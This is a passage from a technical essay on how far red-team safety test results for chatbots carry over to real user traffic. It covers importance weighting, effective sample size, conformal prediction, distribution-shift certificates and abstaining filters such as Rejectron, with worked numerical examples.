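By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average square of w(x) − 1 is the variance of the weights, which statisticians call the chi-squared divergence, χ² = Σ T(x)²/S(x) − 1. The other average square is the variance of g(x) under S. So

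target error ≤ source error + √(χ² · source variance).

In the running example, χ² is 2.77. For a source error of p, the variance is at most p(1 − p), which it reaches if the model fails every time on some prompts and never on the rest. With p = 0.017, this maximum is 0.0167, and the bound is 0.017 + √(2.77 × 0.0167) ≈ 0.23, or 23%. A tester who samples several replies per prompt may be able to show that the variance is smaller. If all prompts of the same kind have the same failure probability, the variance is 0.0018 and the bound falls to 8.7%.

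The largest-weight bound is lower here, but a single rare kind of prompt can make it useless. Suppose a fourth kind replaces some ordinary requests and makes up one in a million red-team prompts and one in a thousand users' prompts. Its weight is 1,000, so the largest-weight bound becomes 1,700%, while the chi-squared bound rises only from 23% to 27%. It is simpler to assume that the model always fails on the fourth kind. This adds 0.1 percentage points to the largest-weight bound for the other three kinds, which still applies, and brings the total to 6.7%.

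### How weights shrink the sample

Both bounds use the true source error, but a tester has only a sample. Weighting makes the sample less informative because a few heavy prompts can dominate the average. If a model fails on every prompt, its target error is 100%, and an unweighted test would measure exactly that. The weighted estimate is the average weight of the sampled prompts, which varies from sample to sample. With 1,000 prompts in the running example, the estimate's standard deviation is √(2.77/1,000), or 5.3 percentage points.

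Cortes, Mansour and Mohri express the loss of information through d, the average squared weight under S, which equals 1 + χ². For a fixed model tested on n prompts, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

target error ≤ weighted estimate + 2M · ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2d · ln(1/δ)/n).

In the square-root term, n appears only as n/d. The sample therefore behaves roughly like n/d prompts drawn from T, and this number is the effective sample size. Here d is 3.77, so 1,000 prompts count as about 265. Testers usually calculate it from the weights in the sample, with the formula that Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use to monitor their estimates:

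effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

The theorem improves on Hoeffding's inequality when M is large but d is not. In the example with four kinds of prompt, M is 1,000 and d is 4.8. With 100,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality allows the estimate to be off by 4.3, which is vacuous. The theorem adds only 0.037 to the estimate.

The average squared weight can be small even when no largest weight exists. In *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi considers two almost identical bell curves, with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and 0.05. Their ratio grows without limit in one tail, but their d is only 1.0025, so weighting wastes almost no data. Cortes and colleagues prove a bound for such cases, although the allowance shrinks more slowly as n grows.

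If users' prompts are more spread out than the red team's, the result can be much worse. Cortes and colleagues show that, for bell curves, d is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. They tested ratios on either side of this limit by training classifiers on weighted points in a plane. The classifiers learned the task at a ratio of 0.75, but at 0.3 their error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training points.

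A common remedy is to cap large weights, but Cortes and colleagues caution that this doesn't always help. Capping is also dangerous in safety testing, because lowering a weight can only lower the estimated failure rate. For a model that fails on 2% of ordinary requests and never on other requests, a cap of 1 would lower the estimate from the correct 1.94% to 0.5%.

### The running example with 1,000 prompts

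Suppose a tester draws 1,000 prompts from S, gets exactly the expected number of each kind, and sees exactly the expected number of failures. The last two columns show each kind's observed failure rate and the upper limit on that rate, both multiplied by that kind's share in T.

| Kind of prompt | Failures / prompts | 95% upper limit on failure rate | Contribution to target error, as observed | Contribution at the upper limit |
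|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful request | 7 / 700 | 1.9% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Ordinary request | 0 / 250 | 1.2% | 0% | 1.16% |
| Disguised harmful request | 10 / 50 | 32% | 0.40% | 0.63% |

The weighted estimate is 0.41%, with a standard error of 0.13 percentage points. Adding two standard errors gives an upper limit of about 0.7%. But this calculation treats the failure rate on ordinary requests as exactly zero, because none of the 250 ordinary prompts tested produced a failure. By the zero-failure formula, that result is compatible with a rate of up to 1.2%. At that upper limit, the target error would be 1.6%, nearly four times the estimate.

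Ordinary requests therefore account for most of the uncertainty, even though the model failed on none of those tested. Testing another 750 without a failure would lower the upper limit on their failure rate from 1.2% to 0.3%, while testing another 700 direct requests would barely change the upper limit on the target error.

### Oversampling dangerous prompts on purpose

Drawing prompts from T avoids the need for weights, but it can be a less efficient way to measure the target error than reweighting red-team prompts. In a random sample of 1,000 users' prompts, the model would fail on about four, and the standard error would be 0.20 percentage points. The 1,000 red-team prompts give a standard error of 0.13 points, and matching that would take about 2,600 users' prompts. The effective sample size of 265 understates the precision of the red-team estimate. It depends only on the weights, so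 it is a good guide when failures are unrelated to them, but in this example all the failures occur on prompts with small weights.

Statisticians use this effect deliberately in importance sampling, where they draw more often from the cases that matter most and then correct for it with weights. Suppose the tester draws a direct request with probability 5%, an ordinary one with 50% and a disguised one with 45%. The standard error then falls to 0.04 points, about a fifth of what it would be with a sample from T.

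The gain can be very large for rare failures. Suppose that one in 100,000 user prompts asks for help with an unusual kind of fraud, and the model complies with a tenth of these requests, so that these failures occur once in a million prompts. A tester who draws half of a 1,000-prompt sample from this group will see about 50 failures, each with a weight of 0.00002. The estimate is 50 × 0.00002/1,000, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 14% of the estimate. A random sample from T would need more than 50 million prompts for the same precision.

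However, this precision applies only to failures in the group the tester thought to oversample. If the other 500 prompts produce no failures, the failure rate on everything else could still be 0.6%, which is 6,000 times the rate the tester measured.

Importance sampling also requires the tester to know the probability of drawing each prompt. In human red-teaming, nobody knows how likely a contractor was to write a particular prompt, and that probability changes with the instructions, the pay and which earlier prompts had worked. A tester can count how many prompts of each kind the red team wrote, but can't tell from these counts how the prompts within a kind compare with users' prompts.

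A tester who has a log of users' prompts can easily set the probability of selecting each one. For example, the tester can give each prompt an automatic danger score, then select high-scoring prompts with probability 1 in 10 and all others with probability 1 in 10,000. The weights are then proportional to 10 and 10,000, respectively. A poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the weights depend on the selection rule and not on whether the selected prompts are really dangerous. The estimate describes the users in the log, who may differ from future users.

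### Estimating weights from text

If the probabilities are unknown, the tester has to estimate the weights. One way is to train a domain classifier on equal numbers of red-team and user prompts. If the classifier estimates that a prompt has probability c of coming from a user, the prompt's estimated weight is c/(1 − c). Small errors in c change the weight a lot when c is close to 1. For example, raising c from 0.99 to 0.995 raises the weight from 99 to 199.

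Shalizi points out that estimating the weights is as hard as estimating a probability density, which is very hard when the inputs have many dimensions. Even exact weights become less useful as dimensions are added. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, cite earlier research that found small effective samples to be more common in high dimensions. For independent features, this happens because the average squared weights multiply. If each of 100 such features has an average squared weight (d) of 1.1, the overall d is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and a million prompts give an effective sample of about 73.

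A tester has to choose between detailed and coarse descriptions of the prompts. A large network that can identify almost every red-team prompt gives them all weights near zero, so the weighted estimate is near zero however often the model failed. Sorting prompts into a few broad kinds keeps the weights stable but doesn't correct for differences within each kind. For example, if the model fails on 60% of users' disguised requests, rather than the 20% measured on the red team's, the target error is 1.2% but the weighted estimate is still 0.41%.

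The shares in T are uncertain too. If 20 of 1,000 sampled user prompts are disguised requests, the 95% interval for their share is roughly 1.2% to 3.1%. Across that interval alone, the estimated target error ranges from 0.26% to 0.62%. The tester also has to recognise the disguised requests, because nobody has labelled users' prompts. If a reviewer or classifier misses half of them, the estimate falls to about 0.21%.

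Testers can rely less on weights by predicting failures directly. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study how to estimate the error of a fixed model when the tester has labelled source data and unlabelled target data. The tester can use the source data to predict how likely the model is to fail on each kind of input, then average these predictions over the target inputs. The tester can also estimate the target error by weighting the source errors. Their estimator combines the two methods, which reduces the effect of moderate mistakes in either. On hospital records, it tracked the true target error more closely than simpler methods.

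Ulichney and Coston's method also covers source data in which only some cases have labels. In red-teaming, this happens when human reviewers judge every reply that an automatic check has flagged but only a tenth of the rest. Each reviewed reply that was not flagged should then count ten times. If reviewers never look at unflagged replies, no weight can correct for the missing labels. The method assumes that the weights have an upper limit and that covariate shift holds. Ulichney and Coston acknowledge that the second assumption cannot be tested directly with the available data.

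### Why a large effective sample can mislead

Developers face a similar problem when they evaluate a new model using graded replies from an old one, a task called off-policy evaluation. The distribution of prompts stays the same, but the distribution of replies changes. In principle, a developer can weight each old reply by the probability that the new model would write it, divided by the probability that the old model would.

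Landesberg and Narayan tried this with 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots. They computed the probabilities by running each reply through the models. As a check, they included a copy of the old model, for which every weight should be 1 and the effective sample size should equal the full sample. It came out at only 26% of the full sample, so the probabilities themselves were unreliable.

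They then stabilised the weights, which raised the effective sample size from below 1% of the sample to above 80%. The estimates still put pairs of models in the right order only 47% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Generating new replies and scoring them with a calibrated automatic judge put 94% of pairs in the right order.

Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure with a lower limit on the standard error. Take a region that has probability α under the target and β under the source, and let σ be the smallest standard deviation of the outcome for any fixed input in that region. Then

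standard error ≥ σ · α/√(β · n),

and a further factor makes it larger if the two distributions also differ within the region. The same reasoning applies to prompts. In the earlier example of a rarely tested language, α is 0.40 and β is 0.0001. If the model fails on a tenth of its replies to every prompt in that language, σ is 0.3, and with 1,000 red-team prompts the standard error is at least 38 percentage points.

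This may not be apparent from the sample. There is a 90% chance that it contains no prompt in that language, in which case all the sampled weights are equal and the formula gives an effective sample size of 1,000, when the true n/d is 0.6. The average weight is a better warning sign, because it should be close to 1 and here is only 0.6. But many testers rescale their weights to average 1, which removes the warning.

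In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) weight old replies using distances in meaning instead of probability ratios. A language model's probability for a reply is the product of its probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word), so small differences between two models accumulate over a long reply. In their simulation, almost all ratios were close to zero once the two distributions barely overlapped. Their method converts each prompt and reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then chooses the weights that minimize the total distance needed to move the old replies onto the new ones. These weights correct the scores of an automatic judge, and the method was more accurate than the alternatives they tested.

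A tester could match red-team prompts to users' prompts in the same way, assuming that the model fails about equally often on prompts with similar meanings, as measured by the representation. This assumption doesn't always hold, as with the earlier question about killing a child process.

### Guarantees built on weights

Some methods use weights to give a guarantee instead of an estimate. Conformal prediction replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. For a safety filter, the set might be "harmful", "harmless" or both, where both means the result is inconclusive. The method uses labelled prompts to set a threshold for including each label. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas, 2019) extends it by counting each labelled prompt according to its weight. If the weights are exact,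 the sets contain the correct label for at least the chosen share of prompts from T, averaged over possible test samples.

The method gives the new prompt a share equal to its weight divided by the total of all weights, including its own. If this share exceeds the error rate the developer allows, the method returns every label. With 1,000 red-team prompts in the running example, an ordinary request has a share of 3.88/1,003.88, or 0.39%. A developer who allows 1% errors can get a definite answer, but one who allows only 0.3% gets both labels for every ordinary request. A prompt in the rarely tested language has a weight of 4,000 and a share of about 87%, so the filter practically always returns both labels. This is sensible for a kind of prompt the red team hardly tested, but it requires the correct weight, which a tester who has overlooked the language won't have.

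Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, allow for uncertainty in the weights. Their framework helps a developer choose the standing instructions for a chatbot by putting an upper limit on some measure of harm, such as the average or the median toxicity of its replies. The version for distribution shift starts from scored source prompts and unscored target prompts, and it has several steps:

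1. A domain classifier produces an interval for the weight of each prompt, and the method uses the midpoint.
2. The method keeps each source prompt with a probability proportional to its estimated weight, so that the kept prompts resemble a sample from T.
3. Standard statistics put an upper limit on the harm scores of the kept prompts.
4. The method raises this limit to allow for errors in the weights.

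The second step, called rejection sampling, keeps about one prompt in M. In the running example, it would keep 258 of 1,000 prompts: 250 ordinary requests, five disguised ones and three direct ones.

Zollo and colleagues tested this version in the opposite direction from the one needed to apply red-team results to deployment. Their source was 40,000 scored samples from Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness data, which contains conversations for training chatbots, and their target was 38,961 unscored prompts from Anthropic's red-team data. They wanted an upper limit on median toxicity for the red-team prompts. Ignoring the shift gave a limit of 0.00078, below the measured median of 0.00083. Correcting for it gave a limit of 0.01541, which held but was nearly 19 times the measured median.

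This is one successful test of a fairly easy case. The source data already included some harmful requests, such as one about sabotaging a roller coaster, so the shift was smaller than it would have been from ordinary conversation alone. The median also gives little information about rare failures. If each reply is scored 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the median is zero whenever the model fails less than half the time. The framework can also bound the average, but the experiment with red-team prompts didn't test this.

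The guarantee has a nominal confidence of 90%, because the weights and the final limit may each be wrong with probability 5%. It assumes covariate shift, a random sample of unscored prompts from T, and densities smooth enough for the intervals in the first step to be valid. Zollo and colleagues say it is unclear how to give a useful bound for an arbitrary shift without data from the target. A developer who has only red-team prompts before release is in this position.

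### Changes in label frequencies and changes in outcomes

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what reweighting can repair in selective predictors, which answer only when they seem reliable enough and otherwise pass the case on. Precision is the share of answers that are correct, and coverage is the share of all requests that get an answer. A certificate is a statement, made with a chosen confidence, that precision is at least some target, here 90%.

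Their experiment used CLINC, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant, some of them out of scope, meaning the assistant can't handle them. In one set of tests, they raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30% without changing what such requests look like. This resembles the difference in the share of harmful prompts between a red team and users. They compared the old answering rule with two rules based on reweighted data.

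| Rule, with 30% of requests out of scope | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule, no correction | 75.3% | not reported |
| Exact weights | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Weights estimated by a domain classifier | 86.7% | 68.7% |

Exact weights restored the precision, but the predictor answered fewer than half of all requests. With estimated weights, it answered more requests, but its average precision was below the 90% target. Errors in the weights therefore affected safety as well as efficiency.

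Part of the loss in coverage comes from having less data. Priye and colleagues calculate that a predictor with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 answered test cases for an 80% chance of certifying 90% precision at 95% confidence. Certifying five groups of requests separately takes 287 cases in each group. The 258 prompts that rejection sampling keeps in the running example could be enough for one certificate, but not for five.

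In another set of tests, Priye and colleagues left the requests unchanged and turned some of the predictor's confident correct answers into errors, much as a tighter content policy would for a safety filter. Since S(x) and T(x) are equal for every request, every weight is 1 and reweighting changes nothing. At a severity of 5%, new labels restored the precision to 91.3% at a coverage of 51.7%. At 10%, none of the repetitions produced a certificate, and the predictor stopped answering.

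A developer who relies on weights would also need to notice when outcomes change. Priye and colleagues tested a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic. When the change had a severity of 2.5%, the monitor detected it within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

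## Testing for shift, and abstaining

Reweighting requires the correct weight for every kind of prompt, including kinds the tester has overlooked. Another approach compares unlabelled user prompts with the red team's, and withholds its guarantee, or its answer to a particular prompt, when the red team's results are not enough to justify it.

### A certificate that a learner can refuse

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a learner that receives labelled prompts from S and unlabelled prompts from T. It either rejects and gives no guarantee, or accepts and returns a filter. In this model, called TDS learning, two conditions must hold with high probability:

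- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, and some filter in H is always right on both S and T, the target error is at most a chosen ε.
- **Completeness:** if the prompts have the same distribution in S and T, the learner accepts.

Without completeness, a learner could achieve soundness by rejecting everything. If no filter in H is always right, the bound on the target error becomes a constant times λ, plus ε. Klivans and his co-authors prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable, as the impossibility theorems suggest. The check on user prompts replaces the assumption of a small divergence, but an accepted certificate still depends on λ.

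A learner could estimate the divergence and accept when it is small. This needs a moderate number of prompts and guarantees an error of at most 2λ + ε, but every known algorithm takes exponential time, even for linear classifiers. Testing whether S and T are the same distribution needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features. A TDS learner is faster because it checks only the statistics of T that affect the filters in H.

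### Why matching moments is enough

The main example is the class of linear classifiers, which theorists call halfspaces, on prompts described by d features. The training prompts follow a standard Gaussian distribution, so each feature independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The hard case is when the correct filter flags almost nothing in S. Suppose it flags prompts more than 4 units from the centre in some direction. Only 0.003% of S lies there, so a sample of 10,000 red-team prompts will usually contain no harmful ones, and the developer cannot learn the direction. A filter that flags nothing would be nearly perfect on S, but much of T could lie beyond the threshold.

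Moments can rule this out. The moment of degree k in a direction is the average of the k-th power of a prompt's position along it. If the second moment of T is 1 in every direction, as for the Gaussian, at most 1/4², or 6.3%, of T can lie more than 4 units out in any direction, since a larger share would push the average above 1. If the fourth moment also has its Gaussian value of 3, the limit is 3/4⁴, or 1.2%. If the sixth moment has its Gaussian value of 15, the limit is 15/4⁶, or 0.37%. The developer can then certify a target error of at most 0.37% for the filter that flags nothing, without knowing the direction.

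To cover every direction, the learner compares the averages of all products of up to k features. With 100 features, there are about 5,000 averages for k = 2, 4.6 million for k = 4, and 1.7 billion for k = 6.

If the training sample contains enough prompts with each label, the learner uses a different check. It estimates the correct filter's weights very accurately, so the filters that remain plausible disagree only in a narrow region. It accepts if few user prompts fall in that region. Combining the two checks gives a running time of d^O(log 1/ε) when some halfspace labels every prompt correctly.

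A more general algorithm also handles labels that no halfspace fits perfectly:

1. Estimate the moments of T up to a chosen degree and reject if any differs noticeably from its value under S.
2. Otherwise, fit a polynomial p to the red-team labels, coded as 1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, and flag the prompts on which p is positive.

To see why this works, take a halfspace f that is always right. The proof places f between two polynomials, so that lower ≤ f ≤ upper for every possible prompt, and the two are close on average over S. For every prompt,

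(p − f)² ≤ 2 · (p − lower)² + 2 · (upper − lower)².

The right-hand side is a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments of T match those of S, the average is nearly the same under both. It is small under S because p fits the labels there, so it is also small under T. Whenever the filter misclassifies a prompt, (p − f)² is at least 1, so the target error is small too. If no halfspace is always right, the proof uses the best joint hypothesis as f, and its errors add the terms in λ.

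The degree must be high, so the running time is d^Õ(1/ε²), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. With d = 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is about 10²⁰⁰ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Other classes, such as convex sets, are harder still. Klivans and colleagues prove that TDS learning of convex sets under Gaussian inputs takes time exponential in d, while ordinary learning takes time exponential in roughly √d.

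### A tighter certificate

Later work on imperfect labels usually guarantees a target error of at most λ + lowest source error in H + ε. For the three filters that search for forbidden phrases, this is 0.07 + 0.05 + ε = 0.12 + ε. In *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Stavropoulos (2026) points out that if S and T are identical, this guarantee allows an error three times the lowest achievable.

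He removes the extra term by training for a different goal. The learner looks for a filter h such that, for every filter f in H,

T(h ≠ f) ≤ source error of f + ε.

The developer can check this with red-team labels and unlabelled user prompts. Now let f be the best joint hypothesis j. The target error of h is at most T(h ≠ j) plus the target error of j, and T(h ≠ j) is at most the source error of j plus ε. The source and target errors of j sum to λ, so the target error of h is at most λ + ε, or 7% plus ε in the example. In general, h has to be a randomised filter.

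Stavropoulos also proves that, for halfspaces under Gaussian inputs, any algorithm that meets this stronger goal using only approximate averages over the data needs time d^Ω(1/ε). Most standard methods, including gradient descent, work this way. The exponent is smaller than the 1/ε² of the best known algorithm, but it still makes a small ε impractical when there are many features.

### Abstaining on single prompts

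A refused certificate leaves the developer without a guarantee for any prompt, even if the red team tested most of what users send. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, instead let the classifier abstain on individual inputs. Their model is called PQ learning, after their names for the source distribution (P) and the target distribution (Q). It limits two rates:

- the probability that a prompt from T gets an answer and the answer is wrong;
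- the probability that the classifier abstains on a prompt from S.

The limit on abstention applies to S, even though users' prompts come from T, because no method can guarantee a low abstention rate on T. T may consist entirely of prompts about which the red-team labels give no information. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the abstention rate on T exceeds the rate on S by at most the total variation distance, so in the running example, 1% abstention on S allows up to 73% on T. Density ratios give a better limit. If no prompt is more than 3.88 times as likely under T as under S, the abstention rate on T is at most 3.88 times the rate on S, or 3.9%.

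Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a filter h on the labelled red-team prompts.
2. Search H for a rival filter that agrees with h on the red-team prompts and disagrees with it on as many of the remaining user prompts as possible.
3. If the rival disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of all user prompts in the sample, abstain wherever the two disagree, and return to step 2.
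4. Otherwise stop, and use h on all prompts that remain.

Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the user prompts, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The error guarantee assumes that the correct labelling f belongs to H and is the same in S and T. Both h and f then fit all the red-team labels, so f is always a possible rival to h. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the user prompts that remain, the search would find a rival at least as different from h as f is, and the algorithm would not stop.

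The rule rarely abstains on S because the rivals agree with h on every red-team prompt in the sample, so it never abstains on those prompts. If H has a bounded VC dimension, a rule that never abstains on a large sample will seldom abstain on new prompts from the same distribution. Without that bound, the rivals could disagree with h on every prompt outside the sample.

In the running example with the four-filter class, only the filter that flags direct and disguised requests makes no errors on a red-team sample containing all three kinds of prompt. No other filter in the class agrees with it on the whole sample, so Rejectron stops at once and never abstains. The basic bound for this filter is 0.72, although its true target error is zero. A moment-matching test would probably not issue a certificate, because ordinary requests are 25% of S and 97% of T. This difference does not affect Rejectron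 here because it does not change which filter is correct.

### How many prompts the guarantee needs

Let v be the VC dimension of H, and let the developer have n labelled red-team prompts and n unlabelled user prompts. With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron abstains on at most a fraction r of S, and at most a fraction 2r of T gets a wrong answer, where

r = √(8v · ln(2n)/n) + 8 · ln(16/δ)/n.

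For v = 10 and δ = 0.05, this gives:

| Prompts from each of S and T | Limit on abstention on S | Limit on wrong answers on T |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29% | 57% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 14,000,000 | 1% | 2% |

In ordinary learning without noise, the error falls roughly in proportion to v/n. Here it falls only in proportion to √(v/n), and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can do better. A developer can trade one rate against the other by changing ε.

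The guarantee also weakens if every filter makes some mistakes. If the best available filter has an error of up to η on both S and T, no method can guarantee that both rates are below √(η/8). Among the phrase-searching filters, the one that flags direct requests has errors of 5% and 2%, so η is 5% and the limit is about 8%.

### Test inputs chosen by an attacker

A variant of the guarantee doesn't require the user prompts to come from any distribution. An attacker who knows the red-team prompts, the trained filter and the code may replace any number of prompts in a batch with any others. With v = 10 and batches of 10,000, wrong answers still make up at most 17% of the batch. If the original prompts came from S, the unaltered prompts that Rejectron declines to answer also make up at most 17% of the batch.

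This is an unusually strong guarantee for safety filters, since some users write prompts to get past them. But Rejectron can abstain only after seeing the batch, and it may still answer a few harmful prompts incorrectly. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running an offensive-image detector daily and inspecting the abstentions afterwards, but a chatbot's harmful reply would already have reached the user by then.

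Their experiments with handwritten letters show why it helps to use the test batch. They trained classifiers on 56,000 lowercase letters, then had an attacker find one misclassified image of each of eight letters and add 3,000 barely altered copies of each to the test set. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain without using test inputs, misclassified all the copies. When the new images were capital letters instead, its error was only 0.8% on the images it classified, but it abstained on 46%. A simplified version of Rejectron's unsupervised variant used a single domain classifier to recognise images typical of the test set. In both experiments, it made few errors and rarely abstained on ordinary lowercase letters.

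A single domain classifier is not enough for the theorem. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) gives an example with halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. The training inputs are a point and its mirror image, and the test inputs are another such pair. Each halfspace gives opposite labels to the two points in a pair, so none can separate training from test inputs. Yet the test labels cannot be inferred from the training labels, so the classifier has to abstain. The paper's algorithm groups inputs by the label the classifier gives them and trains domain classifiers on these groups.

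### Refusing the certificate or refusing requests

A developer can turn an abstaining filter into a certificate by checking how often it abstains on T. If the filter rarely abstains, the developer can use its underlying filter on every prompt, and the error will be at most the wrong-answer rate plus the abstention rate. Otherwise, the developer withholds the certificate.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves the converse for learners that work with any training distribution. A learner that often rejects batches of m prompts from T but seldom rejects batches from S can tell the two kinds of batch apart. Replacing the prompts in a batch one at a time yields a method for telling single prompts apart, with an advantage over chance of around 1/m. Repeating this within smaller and smaller regions divides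 the prompts into three groups. In some regions the learner accepts, so its filter is reliable. Other regions contain mostly prompts from T, and the classifier abstains there. The remaining regions contain so little of T that errors in them hardly matter.

The two models are therefore about equally hard to compute, and both are very hard without assumptions about S, even for halfspaces. An efficient algorithm for either could also learn DNF formulas, which are rules of the form "flag if A and B, or if C and D". Learning these efficiently has been an open problem for decades, and most theorists believe no efficient algorithm exists. Klivans, Patel and their co-authors avoid this difficulty for halfspaces by letting the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees any user prompts. In red-teaming, this would mean asking an expert to judge prompts that the algorithm constructs.

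The models differ more when labels are imperfect. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give an abstaining learner that limits wrong answers on T to

target part of λ + (source part of λ + lowest source error) / η + ε,

where η is now the abstention rate allowed on S. For the phrase-searching filters, the two parts of λ are 0.02 and 0.05, and the lowest source error is 0.05. Ignoring ε, the limit is 0.22 if the filter may abstain on half of S, 0.52 if it may abstain on a fifth, and above 1 if it may abstain on a tenth. An accepted certificate would give 0.12, or 0.07 with Stavropoulos's method. So when the filters are imperfect, the certificate gives a much better limit, provided the learner accepts.

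A few odd prompts can prevent acceptance, though. Suppose 10,000 user prompts match S except for one that lies 20 units from the centre. That prompt alone raises the fourth moment in its direction from 3 to 19, so a moment-matching test would reject the whole batch. An abstaining filter could decline only the odd prompt. Tolerant TDS learners avoid the problem because they must accept whenever the total variation distance is small, and Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and their co-authors show that their method also works in this setting.

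Their algorithm compares the averages of polynomials over S and T, separately for prompts the trained filter flags and prompts it lets through. When a polynomial has a much larger average on T, the algorithm abstains on the prompts where its value is extreme, which removes far more of T than of S. The averages on T only have to stay below a fixed multiple of those on S, so the filter can keep answering when users send only some of the kinds of prompt that the red team tested.

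### What abstention means for a chatbot

In the earlier example, 40% of users' prompts are in a language that a sample of 520 red-team prompts will probably not contain. If H includes a classifier that flags everything in that language and otherwise agrees with h, Rejectron abstains on every prompt in the language. The error on the remaining prompts can be zero, but the filter gives no answer for 40% of users' prompts, even if h would have classified them all correctly.

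The same reasoning applies to a chatbot with fixed replies that passed every test prompt, if H is again a set of possible failure patterns and h is the pattern "never fails". Rejectron searches H for patterns that contain no tested prompts but many of the users' prompts, and has the chatbot abstain on the users' prompts in those patterns. The more failure patterns the developer considers possible, the more often the chatbot abstains.

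If H is rich enough to separate the red team's prompts from users' prompts by writing style, some rival in H will agree with h on the red team's prompts and disagree with it on nearly all the users'. Rejectron then abstains on almost everything users send. Its guarantee allows this because it limits abstention only on S. Most of the declined prompts would be ordinary requests that a red team has little reason to write, such as those for recipes or spreadsheet formulas.

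In the language example, a service with a million prompts a day would have to refuse the 400,000 on which the filter abstains or have human reviewers judge them. The developer could instead have reviewers judge a random sample of these prompts, add the labels to the training set, and run the algorithm again. The new labels would then come from the part of T that the red team missed. A few of them could rule out the rival that flags everything, and the filter would stop abstaining on the language.

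Goldwasser and colleagues warn that abstention can give designers an excuse not to collect representative data, and that it can harm groups for whom the system abstains more often. A chatbot that declines 40% of its requests because they are in one particular language would be an extreme case.

Neither model works before release unless the developer already has prompts from T. Both also miss a change in the correct labels when the prompts stay the same, as can happen when a content policy becomes stricter.

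### Which results reach neural networks

The table lists the main guarantees, where d is the number of features. The times for abstaining learners are for a fixed error and abstention rate.

| Class | What the method can refuse | Assumption about S | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces, one always right | Certificate | Gaussian | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| Halfspaces, any labels | Certificate | Gaussian | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
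| Rules combining a fixed number of halfspaces | Single inputs | Log-concave (such as Gaussian) | Polynomial in d |
| DNF formulas of size s | Single inputs | Uniform over yes/no features | d^O(log² s) |
| Networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units | Certificate | Bounded, without heavy tails | Polynomial |
| Any class of bounded VC dimension | Single inputs | None | Depends on finding the best filter in H |

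*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) contains the results for sigmoid networks and was the first work to give efficient TDS algorithms for neural networks. The networks predict a number, such as a severity score, and the guarantee limits the root of the average squared error. The paper also covers networks of any fixed depth whose units respond smoothly to their inputs, but the running time grows very fast. For a network with one hidden layer of 100 units of arbitrary smooth types and ε = 0.1, the running-time bound is around 2 to the power of 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The results also assume bounded weights, and no language model comes close to meeting all these conditions.

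Rejectron's guarantee covers neural networks in principle, because any network of fixed size has a finite VC dimension. However, the algorithm must find the filter in H that makes the fewest errors on a given sample, which is NP-hard even for simple classes. The guarantee also requires an impractical number of prompts. For a network with a million parameters and a VC dimension of about 10⁸, the limit on abstention drops below 100% only with roughly 20 billion prompts from each distribution.

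Developers can still train a neural network to look for rivals, as Rosenfeld and Garg did with their critic, but the guarantee no longer holds if the search misses the best rival. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) builds on Rejectron to provide a practical test of whether a shift is harmful. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron to systems that learn a task from demonstrations and act over many steps, and certifies whole sequences of actions. For an AI agent, abstaining would mean stopping partway through a task, which may itself cause problems if the agent has already deleted files or sent messages.

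## Measurements of the gap between evaluation prompts and real traffic

The bounds, weights and tests for shift all need a sample of users' prompts. Few people outside the companies that run chatbots have one, which limits who can measure how evaluation prompts differ from real traffic. Kaur compared the wording of two benchmarks with that of ordinary questions from a public chat log. OpenAI used its private logs to forecast how often new models would misbehave, then checked the forecasts after release.

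### How close two benchmarks are to ordinary chat

Kaur compared three sets of prompts: the 520 in AdvBench, 400 from HarmBench (another public collection of harmful requests), and 9,089 opening questions drawn at random from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with chatbots. Kaur converted each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in two ways. The first method counts words and word pairs and gives more weight to rare ones. The second uses a small neural network that gives similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings.

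Measured with word counts, the average similarity was 0.18 among benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and users' questions. Measured with the neural network, the figures were 0.19 and 0.055. By both measures, benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to users' questions.

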